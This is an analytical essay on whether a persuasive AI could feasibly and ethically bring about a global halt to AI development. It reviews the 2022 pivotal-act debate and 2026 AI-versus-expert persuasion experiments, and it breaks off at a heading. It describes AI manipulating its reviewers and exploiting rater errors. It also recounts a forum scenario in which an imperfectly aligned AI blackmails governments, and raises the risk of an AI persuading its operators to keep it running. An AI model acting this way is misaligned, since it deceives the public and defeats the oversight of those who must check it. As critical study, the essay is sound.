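# Using persuasive AI to bring about a halt in AI development: feasibility and ethics

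## What a persuasion-based pivotal act would be

A pivotal act is a single action, usually taken with a powerful AI, that prevents anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. The term comes from researchers around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who expect that AI systems far more capable than people would by default kill everyone. Most of the acts they discuss rely on force or on technology that does not exist yet. In a persuasion-based pivotal act, an AI would instead use argument to convince publics and governments to stop AI development themselves, by law and treaty. The idea has circulated mainly in online discussions among people who take the danger seriously.

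Their reasoning starts from competition. Suppose one laboratory learned to build a very capable AI that reliably does what its developers intend. Other laboratories would keep building, some with less care, and a failure at any one of them could cause the catastrophe. If the first laboratory held back, the others could still continue. There may also be little time. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. On this view, a safe AI helps only if its owners use it to change what everyone else is able to do.

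People who think the danger is small have much less reason to want such an act, and AI researchers disagree widely about how large it is. Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, cite a 2023 survey of respondents at leading AI conferences. In it, 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI outperforming people at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

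Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, uses "burn all GPUs" as his stock example of a pivotal act. In the example, an AI builds microscopic machines that spread through the open world and destroy GPUs (graphics processing units), the chips on which companies train and run large AI models. Whoever did this would also have to keep factories from making more. Yudkowsky means the example to indicate roughly how much power a pivotal act takes, and does not recommend carrying it out. In a comment on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch, he added that he chose the phrase to be frank about how frightening such acts are, since vague proposals sound milder than they are.

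Persuasion looks far more acceptable. It destroys nothing, and legislators and officials would end AI development through legal decisions that they could later reverse. The difference matters because of the Overton window, the range of policies and actions that a society treats as acceptable to propose. Joseph Overton developed the idea at the Mackinac Center, an American think tank, to explain to prospective donors why they should fund an organisation that cannot pass laws. He argued that politicians can pass only what falls within a narrow range of popular ideas. According to Rebecca Brown, writing on an Oxford practical ethics blog, he thought that advocates should focus on shifting that range, because almost no politician will back a policy that the public finds unacceptable.

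Yudkowsky holds that every known pivotal act lies outside the Overton window. Campaigning for a law is well inside it in any democracy, but the law itself, a worldwide stop to the development of more capable AI, may not be. In that case, the AI would have to move the window by changing public opinion, as Overton wanted think tanks to do, on a very large scale. Politicians sometimes move the window themselves by endorsing a policy outside it, but the Mackinac Center considers this rare.

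Persuasion also becomes less distinct from force towards the end of the plan, because states would enforce a ban on AI development against people who were never persuaded. In a comment under Critch's essay, Yudkowsky raised this issue about a different proposal, a global network that would shut down rogue AI. He asked what violence the network's builders would inflict on countries that refused to let them monitor their computers. The same question applies to a treaty to stop AI development.

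The plan is also only partly a single act. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* contrasts a pivotal act with a pivotal process, an equally large change that many people and institutions bring about, none of them acting alone. Critch grants that a process requires more coordination, but thinks it may be more feasible and involve less extreme risk. With persuasion, one project would begin the change, using one AI and aiming at one outcome, but legislatures, courts and foreign governments would have to carry it out. How far they used their own judgement would depend on how the AI had convinced them.

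Persuasion, in the ordinary sense, is trying to change what people believe or do by communicating with them. Propaganda is organised, one-sided persuasion of a mass audience on behalf of a cause or a state, and it can consist entirely of true statements. Manipulation influences people by bypassing or misleading their judgement, though philosophers dispute the exact definition. A campaign for a halt could take any of these forms, but the argument that it is more acceptable than burning GPUs is strongest if it uses only honest persuasion.

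### What a halt requires

A halt is an enforced stop to the development of more capable AI in every country able to build it. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, for example, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states that bans training any new model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, the elementary arithmetic steps that a chip performs). Developers would need approval and monitoring for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, but not for smaller ones. The upper limit is well below the scale at which companies already work. By Scher and colleagues' figures, the developers of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two openly released models from 2025, used about four and five times that limit, respectively.

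To check compliance, governments would have to know where the chips are. They would trace existing chips through supply records, intelligence work, power consumption and whistleblowers, and track new ones from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips.

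Controlling chips would not be enough, because better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. By one estimate, the computation needed falls to a third each year. If that trend continued, a little over four years of unrestricted research would let a run of 10²² FLOP, which needs no approval, match one that now takes 10²⁴. The agreement therefore restricts research as well, which would directly affect perhaps thousands or tens of thousands of people with the relevant skills. Existing AI services would continue, as would narrow applications such as self-driving cars. The coalition would first use export controls, diplomacy and sanctions against states that stayed out or cheated, and could escalate to other ways of disrupting a project. The restrictions might last for decades.

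Even a joint American and Chinese halt would not be enough without enforcement elsewhere, because by one estimate the next closest country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for all this does not exist, but they believe it would come if people, including world leaders, understood the risk. A persuasion-based pivotal act rests on the same belief, and there is reason to doubt it. A government may accept that advanced AI is dangerous and still want to have it before a rival does, particularly if it cannot tell whether the rival has stopped. Agreeing that AI should slow down also does not commit voters to accepting foreign inspectors in their country's data centres or a ban on parts of computer science.

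### The chain of steps

At least eight steps separate a persuasive AI from an enforced halt. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides some recent evidence on these steps from four experiments that set AI systems against human persuaders.

1. Build the system. The project needs an AI that persuades well enough and is still safe to run. Yudkowsky denies that any AI weak enough to be harmless could carry out a pivotal act of any kind.
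2. Reach people. Platforms and messaging services control who can contact whom, and people have to give the AI their time. Participants in the attitude experiments were volunteers in online surveys whose conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that such conditions are hard to reproduce elsewhere.
3. Change their views. The AI has to move opinion on a halt in particular, while opponents argue the other way, possibly with systems as capable as its own.
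4. Make the change last. When the researchers asked participants again five to ten months later, the average effect of the AI on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9.
5. Turn opinion into political action. People who agree with a policy may still not vote on it, write to a representative or give money. Earlier work that Hackenburg and colleagues cite found that the effects of AI persuasion on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated.
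6. Pass a law in one state. Legislators who favour a halt would have to put it ahead of other business, over the resistance of an industry with a great deal of money at stake.
7. Bring in rival states. The campaign has to succeed again under other political systems, including some where public opinion has little hold on the government and the state controls what people read.
8. Enforce the halt. Persuasion cannot find a hidden data centre. Governments have to carry out the inspections, and their successors have to keep doing so.

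Each step depends on the ones before it, so the plan's chance of success is the product of each step's chance, given that the earlier steps succeeded. If every step had a 90 per cent chance, the plan would work about 43 per cent of the time; at 70 per cent each, less than 6 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, since the steps are not equally hard and a campaign can retry a failed step if there is time. A campaign that stalls after one country has passed a law may still slow development somewhat, but it would not be a pivotal act, because others could go on building.

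### How persuasive the AI would have to be

Discussions of "superhuman persuasion" often conflate two very different abilities. One is expert-beating persuasion, which means changing minds more, on average, than skilled human persuaders do in the same setting. AI systems have reached this level in text conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI shifted people's agreement with British policy proposals by 4.6 points more, on a 0 to 100 scale, than elite competitive debaters did. Even so, only 48 per cent of participants who had opposed a proposal supported it immediately after talking with the AI.

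Near-irresistible persuasion is the hypothetical ability to convince almost anyone of almost anything. In *Persuasion Tools*, a post he labels as speculation, Kokotajlo (2020) quotes the writer Wei Dai, who describes a system where a user enters any conclusion and a target audience and gets back the most convincing arguments for that audience. Such a tool could be limited, according to another passage in the post, because people who came to treat arguments as a security risk might stop taking them at face value at all.

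OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which describes how the company would handle catastrophic risks, also defines four levels of persuasive ability. A "Low" model is about as persuasive as a poor-quality article. A "Medium" model matches ordinary human material, such as a newspaper opinion piece or a conversation with a typical person. A "High" model is as effective as someone who can change a whole country's politics, and a "Critical" model could persuade almost anyone to act against their own natural interest. The AI in the 2026 experiments did better than "Medium", since it beat ordinary people by a wide margin in one-to-one conversation. Whether it comes near "High" is harder to judge, because changing a country's politics takes reach and repetition that the experiments did not test.

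Under its 2023 rules, OpenAI would not release a model that remained above "Medium" risk after safeguards, and would stop developing one that remained at "Critical". The company has since dropped this part of the scheme. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI would stop testing models for persuasion risk before release. It would instead rely on its terms of service, which restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and on monitoring for violations. A group using a commercial model to campaign for a halt could therefore run into the developer's rules before it reached any voter.

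Some writers expect abilities between the two levels. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that a powerful AI could get most people to do something slightly crazy and outside the current Overton window. People would already rely on the AI for much of what they know, so it would not have to win a debate. It would present false claims as helpfully as true ones, and other sources that trace back to the same AI would appear to support them. An AI that used this method to bring about a halt would be deceiving the public.

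The difficulty of the steps in the chain depends heavily on the level of persuasion. With near-irresistible persuasion, changing opinion, passing laws and winning over rival governments would only require reaching the right people. But whoever controlled such a system could also obtain almost any other law, and if the system's aims differed from those of its operators, it could persuade them first. Expert-beating persuasion is much less alarming, but most of the difficulty of each step remains, and opponents can obtain the same advantage. The evidence so far concerns only this lower level.

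### The public or a few decision-makers

A campaign could persuade the public to press their governments for a halt, or it could directly persuade the people who can order one. Human persuaders already use a version of the direct route. A commenter on *Open letter to doomers*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the "Direct Institutional Plan" of Gabriel Alfour and his organisation ControlAI, which is to work out how to stop AI and then persuade the people who together can stop it, most of them legislators. According to the commenter, ControlAI had spoken with more than 100 British politicians.

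Persuading politicians directly takes far fewer conversations, and campaigners can return to the same people, so it matters less if the effects fade. It may also be the only route in states where the public has little influence. But politicians have advisers, party managers and lobbyists who will answer an AI's arguments, and results from strangers in online surveys are weak evidence of how a minister would respond. A convinced minister also still faces the limit that Overton described, and may lose office for proposing what voters reject. And since a halt might have to last for decades, a campaign that convinced only the current officials would have to convince their successors too.

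## The 2022 dispute over whether an AI could safely persuade the world to stop

In 2022 three researchers publicly disagreed about whether anyone should plan a pivotal act. Yudkowsky thought the world needed one and that no harmless AI could carry it out. Critch thought planning one added to the danger. Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), rejected the whole idea. All three treated persuasion as a side issue, but their arguments apply to it, and commenters on their posts explicitly proposed using persuasive AI.

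### Yudkowsky's dilemma

Yudkowsky made his case in *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that matches or exceeds people at most kinds of thinking) will kill everyone. He starts from the competition between laboratories, estimating that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, because chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He argues that an agreement among the large companies to hold back would only delay this unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide.

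Yudkowsky argues that a weak AI is safe but cannot stop other developers. A sponge is also very safe, he says, but building one does not prevent Facebook's AI researchers from destroying the world six months later. In a passage that Critch quotes, he applies this reasoning to persuasion. He writes that setting GPT-4 loose on Twitter to give scientifically literate arguments about everything "will be cool", but Facebook would carry on. If someone stopped Facebook, an open-source project might destroy the world a year later.

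A much stronger persuader might succeed where GPT-4 would fail. But Yudkowsky considers an AI dangerous once it is smart enough to manipulate people as if they were machinery and has any two-way channel of contact with them. A persuader needs such a channel. He thinks developers get only one attempt with an AI that dangerous, because one with the wrong aims would kill everyone before developers could correct it.

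Together these points form a dilemma, though he does not combine them into an argument about persuasion. Let P be the level of ability at which an AI's persuasion would bring about a halt, and D the level at which it could do catastrophic harm if its aims were wrong. A system could carry out the plan and still be passively safe (unable to do great harm, whatever its aims) only if its ability were at least P and less than D. Yudkowsky's claim that no weak pivotal act exists implies that, for persuasion, P is higher than D.

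Developers could still use a strong persuader, but they would have to get its aims right first. Yudkowsky compares such systems to nuclear reactor cores, which stay safe only while someone actively maintains the properties that keep them from melting down. But he would accept an AI that could carry out a pivotal act with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. If he is right, persuasion loses much of its appeal, because it does not get around the alignment problem.

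Yudkowsky's main argument against weak persuaders is that if a task were easy enough for a weak AI, people could do it now without one. People cannot persuade the world to stop AI development because opponents of roughly equal ability resist them, so they would need a system able to find solutions that they could not. This is convincing where campaigners lack cleverness, but they may also lack staff. An AI no more skilled than an ordinary campaigner could hold millions of conversations at once, which no human organisation can afford. Still, the companies that a halt would put out of business could run such systems too, and they own far more computing power than any campaign group.

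His GPT-4 example is also weak, because a system that argues about everything is a poor stand-in for one that argues for a single law. AI systems have since become more persuasive than his example implied. One beat elite debaters at persuasion in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, and AI development has not stopped. This outcome fits his prediction but hardly tests it, because nobody has yet used such a system in a national campaign for a halt.

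The argument about strongly persuasive AI depends on how far skills generalise. Yudkowsky holds that nobody can build a system that drives red cars but not blue ones, because whatever solves one problem solves the other. By the same reasoning, a system that could talk a parliament into banning AI could also talk its operators into giving it more freedom. A commenter under an earlier essay of Critch's made a similar point about nanomachines. The commenter thought an AI that excelled only at designing them would not be enough, so building a safe AI for the task would be little easier than solving alignment in full.

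However, a system's danger depends on more than its persuasive skill. A system that answers a volunteer's questions for fifteen minutes, with no memory of earlier conversations and no other tools, has little opportunity to do harm even if it argues very well. Bringing about a halt would require a system that could plan over years, deal with officials in several countries, and respond to opponents. Yudkowsky's warning applies much better to a system like that.

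### Systems of intermediate strength

How much persuasion a halt would take also depends on how close a society already is to wanting one. In a comment on the earlier essay, *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), one reader described a trade-off between technical and political ability. Someone who could build an immensely powerful, aligned AI in a basement would need no political support, and someone with unlimited political power would need no AI. Any realistic plan needs some of both, and having more of one reduces the need for the other.

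A persuasive AI would turn technical ability into political ability, and a modest one might be enough to bring about a halt after a serious AI accident. The same reader thought that a shock does not make political actors smarter but can change their priorities, which favours people who have prepared. His example was COVID-19, when anyone who had already met the American drug regulators, built vaccine factories and designed emergency trials would have won approval much sooner.

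So P may fall below D at some times and in some countries. But if it falls far enough, human campaigners can win without an AI. The plan therefore needs a situation in which people would fail alone but succeed with the help of a still-harmless AI. Yudkowsky sees no reason why such a gap should exist. He estimates neither P nor D, however, so he seems too confident that it doesn't. A weak system could more plausibly help an existing campaign than persuade the world by itself.

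Some of Yudkowsky's readers discussed the smaller task of persuading the other developers. One suggested that the leading AI, once aligned, would be well placed to persuade and trade with them. Another proposed that the AI could explain how to make their own systems safe, or give them a safe design. A sceptic replied that at least two heads of AI projects had kept the same views on the danger for decades despite hearing good counter-arguments. He added that as the number of developers grows, the chance that at least one refuses approaches certainty.

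An illustrative calculation supports him. If each of twelve developers independently had a 95 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one refused would be about 46 per cent. With fifty developers, it would be about 92 per cent.

A law binds even those who voted against it, which is a strong reason to aim at publics and governments instead of developers. An international halt would still need each country's agreement, though, because no legislature can bind a country that stays out of a treaty. The sceptic doubted, for instance, that Russia would arrest programmers and shut down companies on friendly advice from American politicians.

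### Checking a system that can persuade its checkers

Yudkowsky thinks that no one could tell whether an AI persuasive enough to matter was safe to use by inspecting its plans. If the AI can do something people cannot, it must be using knowledge they lack, so they could not work out all the consequences. An AI that understood its situation could also choose what to show them. He adds that people understand their own minds poorly, as optical illusions and hypnosis suggest, and might see a strategy work on someone without knowing why.

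These worries apply to any powerful AI, but persuasion makes them worse because a persuasive AI's output acts directly on the judgement of the people reviewing it. If reviewers come away convinced that the system is honest and a halt is right, they cannot tell from their conviction alone whether they heard a sound argument or a skilful bad one. Training has the same weakness. Yudkowsky argues that people make systematic errors when they rate an AI's answers, so a system trained to earn high ratings learns to exploit those errors.

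*Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano's June 2022 reply, disputes the claim that people could not check what an AI proposes. He writes that in practical research and development, checking a solution is much easier than producing one in almost every field. He calls Yudkowsky's view "probably wrong and clearly overconfident".

Each of them seems right about part of the job of persuasion. Operators can check an AI's factual claims against independent sources and test in a small trial how much it changes opinions. They would find it much harder to tell what the system had left out, whether it had exploited one person's private fears, or what millions of people would do a year after it convinced them. A failed engineering experiment usually reveals the mistake, but the public may not find out for years that it has come to believe something false.

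Checking becomes easier if the AI's output is evidence that anyone can test. One forum contributor suggested asking an AI for rigorous mathematics or repeatable experiments showing how alignment fails. He thought it easier to judge whether a described failure is real than whether a system can never fail. Mistakes would also matter less. If half the problems the AI found turned out to be harmless, the warning might still save everyone, whereas wrongly believing a system safe would be fatal.

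He saw several weaknesses in his own idea. An AI able to do this work might already be dangerous, and its discoveries might help people build more capable systems. It could also describe a misleading set of problems, so that developers who solved them all would wrongly believe their AI was aligned. His view that false alarms do little harm holds only for someone who already thinks that building advanced AI is much worse than doing without it. Legislators still deciding that question would need to know how many of the warnings were mistaken, and a campaign that withheld the figure would mislead them.

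An AI's support for a halt would not show that its aims were good, either. An AI with quite different aims from its operators' could campaign for a halt just as hard, because a halt would prevent anyone from building a rival to it.

### Critch's argument from intentions

Critch had published *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* in April 2022. He says he had heard dozens of people argue, at least a dozen of them seriously, that the first group to build safe AGI should use it to shut down every other project by force. Critch counts a method as forcible if it violates, or threatens to violate, private property or "public communication norms". This includes hacking into competitors' computers, sending tiny robots to destroy their hardware, and making threats. It also includes "social sabotage", meaning "auto-generating mass media campaigns to shut down competitor companies by legal means".

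On this definition, a campaign can be forcible even if it results in an ordinary law. Elsewhere in the essay, he wants humanity to be able to destroy an out-of-control AI's hardware, and prefers such narrowly aimed methods to attacks with wide side effects "like explosives or brainwashing campaigns".

He does not say which communication norms a campaign has to break. An AI that pretends to be thousands of ordinary citizens plainly breaks some. It is less clear whether the phrase covers a campaign that makes only true claims and is open about using an AI. He lists automated campaigns without exception, perhaps because he objected to automation itself, or perhaps because he was thinking only of deceptive campaigns.

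He objects mainly to the intention, which he thinks does harm long before anyone acts on it. An institution that plans to shut down all the others has to hire people willing to be hostile towards the rest of the world, and neighbouring institutions then stop trusting it. As it grows, its members begin to suspect new colleagues who disagree with the official line. If it obtains a powerful technology, its staff feel pressure to use the technology before competitors can defend themselves, which makes rash decisions more likely.

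Rival laboratories learn of the plan, partly from staff who change jobs, and hurry to reach AGI first so that someone else's plan does not decide their future. They may also fear for their physical safety, because an attack on their hardware could hurt people nearby. Critch expects both reactions to make everyone take more risks.

Only part of this applies to persuasion. A media campaign gives rivals no reason to fear injury, but if they believed that the leading company meant to have them outlawed, they would have a reason to hurry and perhaps to build persuasive systems of their own. The distrust would probably be worst if the company kept its plan secret. A campaign group that builds no AI would cause less distrust because it would gain no lead from a ban, though it would still need to get a system from somebody who builds AI.

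Critch predicts these effects but gives no example of a laboratory that suffered them. He notes with relief that leading companies do not seem to hold the pivotal-act philosophy. His predictions are plausible, but he does not establish how large the harm would be, which matters when someone replies that the alternative is extinction.

Critch accepts that other projects would be dangerous, but denies that the first group must therefore stop them itself. A company will probably develop other surprising abilities before it has AGI. It can show these to neutral but influential outsiders who had not believed them possible, and who can then help regulate the technology. Such demonstrations are also persuasion, but the outsiders see real abilities and decide for themselves what to do.

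### The replies on cooperation and a pivotal process

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied in the comments on the LessWrong copy of *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* that acting alone was still "multiple orders of magnitude" more likely to succeed. Other commenters pointed to Yudkowsky's suggested test of whether campaigners could first get governments to stop gain-of-function research (experiments that make viruses more infectious or more deadly).

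Wentworth's claim implies that the cooperative route has at most a 1 per cent chance of success, because several orders of magnitude means a factor of at least 100 and no probability can exceed 1. If acting alone worked one time in ten, cooperation would work at most one time in a thousand. Doubts about how well governments respond to risk make a low figure reasonable, but they do not by themselves support one that low. By Critch's argument, the comparison must also count the extra risk from rivals who know of the plan and race to pre-empt it.

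Another commenter on *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* described what they thought was the main point of disagreement. People who favour pivotal acts imagine a world like the present one, in which most organisations are not worried about extinction from AI. Telling these people that the job belongs to the United Nations does not help if they cannot make the United Nations care. In the commenter's words, "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." People who expect institutions to be persuadable generally do not want one group to act alone.

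A persuasion-based pivotal act appeals to someone who doubts that humans will persuade institutions but thinks an AI could. Critch, by contrast, was hopeful because he expected institutions to respond as advances in the technology made the evidence clearer.

In June 2022 Critch proposed an alternative, the pivotal process. He quoted Yudkowsky's passage on weak pivotal acts and agreed with most of it. He argued that if no AI is both powerful enough to carry out a pivotal act and weak enough to be safe, no single group should be allowed to try. A process could advance one piece at a time, without changing the whole world at once. The institutions involved would not keep alarming others with the possibility of a unilateral takeover, and laboratories would not have to be staffed with people who think like "villains", a phrase he took from Wentworth. He did not claim that humanity would manage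 the coordination.

His example was an "AI immune system", in which companies and states would make the whole internet far more secure and install a network of devices that could disable computers running rogue AI with electromagnetic pulses. Yudkowsky thought this too vague to compare with burning GPUs. He asked who would control the "world global dictatorship" behind the devices, and whether its AI drones would kill political leaders who opposed it. Another commenter thought such a device would in practice be a warhead, and asked whether a network in the United States would fire a missile into China if it appeared to detect a rogue AI there, even though China had never agreed to the plan.

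These objections weaken the example more than the general idea. Critch had set aside whether the immune system he described would be enough, because he wanted to discuss who should make such a change. Even so, Yudkowsky was right that spreading a task among many institutions does not make the result gentle. Fifty parliaments could each vote for one part of a surveillance system and still create worldwide surveillance.

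Another commenter on Critch's essay thought that people should openly tell the whole truth and stop trying to work around the Overton window. That would suit an honest campaign for a halt, but the campaign would have to describe the inspections and penalties as well as the danger, and some of the public might then support it less.

### The proposals for a persuasive AI

The closest suggestion to a persuasion-based pivotal act appeared in the same discussion as Wentworth's reply. Commenters had been talking about destroying GPUs, which seemed to require enormous military strength if governments opposed it. Someone answered that a pivotal act need not anger governments, and gave AGI-driven propaganda as an example.

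The reply was that such an act would amount to an AGI-powered world government. This objection is serious if the persuasion is nearly irresistible, because the same system could get almost any other law passed as easily as a ban. Its operators might use it only once, but the public could not hold them to that. The objection is weaker if the system only improves an argument many people already find convincing, because the public could still reject whatever its operators proposed next.

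Another commenter observed that a media campaign in the United States would not stop China. Someone also compared propaganda to a virus that makes people favour a ban. Both could lead to a law with majority support without destroying any property. Yet almost everyone would call the virus an attack, because the infected would not have judged the question for themselves. Honest argument is different because people can weigh and reject it, but near-irresistible persuasion may be closer to the virus than to a debate.

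A forum contributor made a longer proposal. He thought that a pivotal act could consist simply of changing many people's minds for good. He first described an AI that tries to take over the world and narrowly fails, killing tens of thousands to millions of people. In the backlash, the major powers ban further AI development and threaten force against any country that resumes it. He said that causing this deliberately would be an incredibly dumb idea, and he used the scenario only to show how public opinion could change.

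In his more hopeful story, developers build a roughly aligned superintelligence and ask it to do alignment research. It tells them that it is not well aligned, that creating it was an extremely dangerous gamble, and that it is about to shut itself down. They ask what will stop a rival from building another. So, before shutting down, the AI blackmails, fast-talks or otherwise manipulates the governments of all the major powers into banning AI research. It also gives the public clear evidence that it could have done far worse, so the governments will not change their minds later.

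This plan involves blackmail, which is well outside persuasion in the ordinary sense. The plan also offers the developers no protection, because everything depends on an imperfectly aligned AI choosing to stop when its work is done. The developers do not even choose the plan. An AI with slightly different aims could use the same influence over governments to stay switched on.

A reply to the failed-takeover story raised a problem that affects both stories. Governments that had just watched an AI nearly take over might try to build their own, believing they would be more careful than the people who had failed. The writer put the chance of a lasting ban at well below 50 per cent, and probably under 10. He thought the proposal rested on the common planning mistake of predicting how a government would react by imagining what you would do in its place. A demonstration of overwhelming ability can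 frighten an audience into a ban, but it also shows them what they might gain from having such a system.

A third participant in the wider debate thought that pivotal acts try to solve a political problem with technology. On this view, either a majority agrees to restrict AI and enforces its decision on a minority, or a minority uses overwhelming power to impose restrictions on everyone else. AI persuasion combines elements of both. A law restricting AI would have majority support, but a small group would have used a powerful machine to produce that support. If people could easily find opposing arguments and examine the AI's evidence, the outcome would be close to ordinary politics. Without those conditions, the majority would be carrying out a decision made by the small group.

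### Christiano's reply and later views

In his reply, Christiano accepts much of Yudkowsky's pessimism about politics. He agrees that a policy of not building powerful AI would need a kind of international coordination that has often failed even when the stakes were clear and the temptation to cheat was much smaller. He once thought humanity had about even odds of rising to a large new challenge, but the response to COVID-19 made him less confident.

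Christiano still finds the idea of a pivotal act misguided, because no single act has to remove the whole danger. Aligned AI systems could reduce it in several ways at once, by advancing alignment research, convincingly demonstrating what unaligned AI might do, and taking up resources and opportunities that an unaligned system would otherwise use to grow. He expects AI to become useful for such work, including alignment research, before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. If he is right, intermediate systems would matter a great deal even if none of them could bring about a halt alone.

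Christiano also objects to the power that many pivotal acts would create. A laboratory strong enough to restrict everyone's access to powerful computers could dictate a new world order, and governments would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky underestimates how strongly they would respond. A halt through ordinary policy would be an unusual success by historical standards, but Christiano thinks it is much more likely than Yudkowsky thinks survival is. His objection concerns overwhelming hard power, but it would also apply to near-irresistible persuasion, since states would have similar reasons to fear a company that could replace their policies by talking to their citizens.

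Yudkowsky has acknowledged elsewhere that solving alignment would leave a social problem. He thinks this problem looks less impossible than alignment, but he does not know how to solve it. He could not imagine the owners of the big AI laboratories, or their governments, knowingly agreeing to a deliberate pivotal act. He found it easier to imagine Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, setting up a closed team or making an emergency pact with Singapore. The person he was answering doubted that a small state could keep the AI, because larger governments would be tempted to seize it along with its developers.

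Getting a company's permission to use its AI for persuasion would also be a problem. In the debate about whether a law-abiding AI could protect the world, one participant doubted that a careful company would let its system run a mass campaign, even to counter disinformation. The caution needed to align a powerful persuasive AI may also keep a company from using it on the public.

Later writers mostly argued about what should count as pivotal. According to *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, the original definition covers only actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later, and it came with a warning against stretching the term. By that standard, persuading governments to pause for ten years is not a pivotal act unless people use the time to make the future safe. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* proposes the term "AI defense system"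 instead, partly because it leaves open what form the protection should take.

The 2023 post *Pivotal Acts might Not be what You Think they are* concedes that a pivotal act may begin without giving anyone much control over the world. Persuasion would be one such beginning. But every example its author knows of still has to end in a powerful controlling structure that prevents misaligned AGI. Another forum participant asked what would physically happen if the public became convinced of the danger and someone still tried to build an AGI, perhaps 20 or 40 years later, when better algorithms had made it easier.

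The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is more detailed than what Critch or Yudkowsky offered in 2022. It relies on many governments, as Critch wanted, but it also includes measures against countries that refuse to join, the sort of coercion Yudkowsky had accused Critch of leaving vague.

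## AI against expert human persuaders: the 2026 experiments

When Yudkowsky and Critch were arguing in 2022, there was little evidence that an AI could persuade better than a skilled person. One system had failed to match professional debaters, and other early systems were on average only about as persuasive as people. Hackenburg and colleagues, based mainly at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI systems), provided such evidence in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. They compared AI systems with 295 human persuaders, including world-champion debaters, in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI was more persuasive than every group of humans, and lost its lead only when the researchers made it write as briefly and as slowly as a person.

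### How the experiments worked

The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, at about £12 an hour. They preregistered all four experiments, meaning they filed their plans before collecting any data. This makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards.

In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals. Every proposal mentioned a drawback. One would let in more immigrants even if this strained public services, and another would raise the state pension age even if more people in demanding jobs had to work into their late sixties. The rating was the average of three answers on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then paired the participant at random with an AI or a human, who argued for the proposal in a live text chat. The chats lasted two to ten exchanges, with a median of six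 exchanges and 14 minutes. Participants did not learn whether their partner was a human or an AI. After the chat, they rated the proposal again.

A control group instead chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic, because people may change their answers a little just from being asked twice. A persuader's effect is the difference in average final agreement between the people who talked with that persuader and the control group, adjusted for each person's starting view and the proposal. If the control group ended at 50 and a comparable group ended at 60, the effect would be 10 points. This could mean that everyone moved by 10 points, or that a fifth of the group moved by 50 and the rest did not move.

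The AI persuaders were six models from four companies, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. The researchers told the models to persuade by providing information, the strategy that had worked best in earlier research.

### The human persuaders

The weakest human group was 132 ordinary Prolific workers, who had no preparation and could earn a £10 bonus by finishing in the top tenth. To find better amateurs, the researchers ran a three-week, four-round tournament with 1,154 people and invited roughly the best tenth. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. The 19 professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

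In every group except the ordinary workers, participants competed for four prizes of £250 to £1,000. Tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, which averaged about £8 or more and increased the better they did relative to the AI. The debaters had the further advantage of choosing the ten proposals, voting for those they expected to argue most persuasively.

| Human group | People | Preparation | Effect of the humans (points) | AI's lead (points) |
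|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Prolific workers | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the proposals | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | About 13 conversations in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | Three weeks' notice, eight hours of paid research, about five practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached debaters | 43 | As above, plus their first 20 or so scored conversations and eight hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

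The coached debaters were members of the elite group who returned for the second experiment. A coaching tool let them talk with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. It also showed them how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written in their place at any point. Nobody had told the debaters how persuasive they were before, so this was their first chance to learn from their results.

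Coaching made their messages 19 per cent longer, with 54 per cent more checkable claims. But their persuasiveness rose by only about 1 point, which is too small an increase for the researchers to rule out chance.

The canvassers did slightly worse than the tournament winners, who were amateurs. This result is harder to interpret because canvassers normally speak to people aloud, and a typed chat may have kept them from using much of their skill.

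### How consistent the lead was

The AI led on all ten proposals, by between 3.0 and 9.6 points, and its advantage did not come from a few poor opponents. The best human estimate, for one of the coached debaters, was 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI. Individual scores are uncertain because an elite debater held only about 18 scored conversations in the first experiment. Even so, fewer people appeared to beat the AI than would be expected by chance if they had all been as persuasive as the AI.

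The AI did especially well with people who started out against a proposal. Of these, 48 per cent supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the various groups of human persuaders. These figures count everyone who moved from opposition to support, so they may include people who were mildly opposed and shifted only slightly. Participants also gave their answers minutes after hearing one side of the case.

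### Why the AI won

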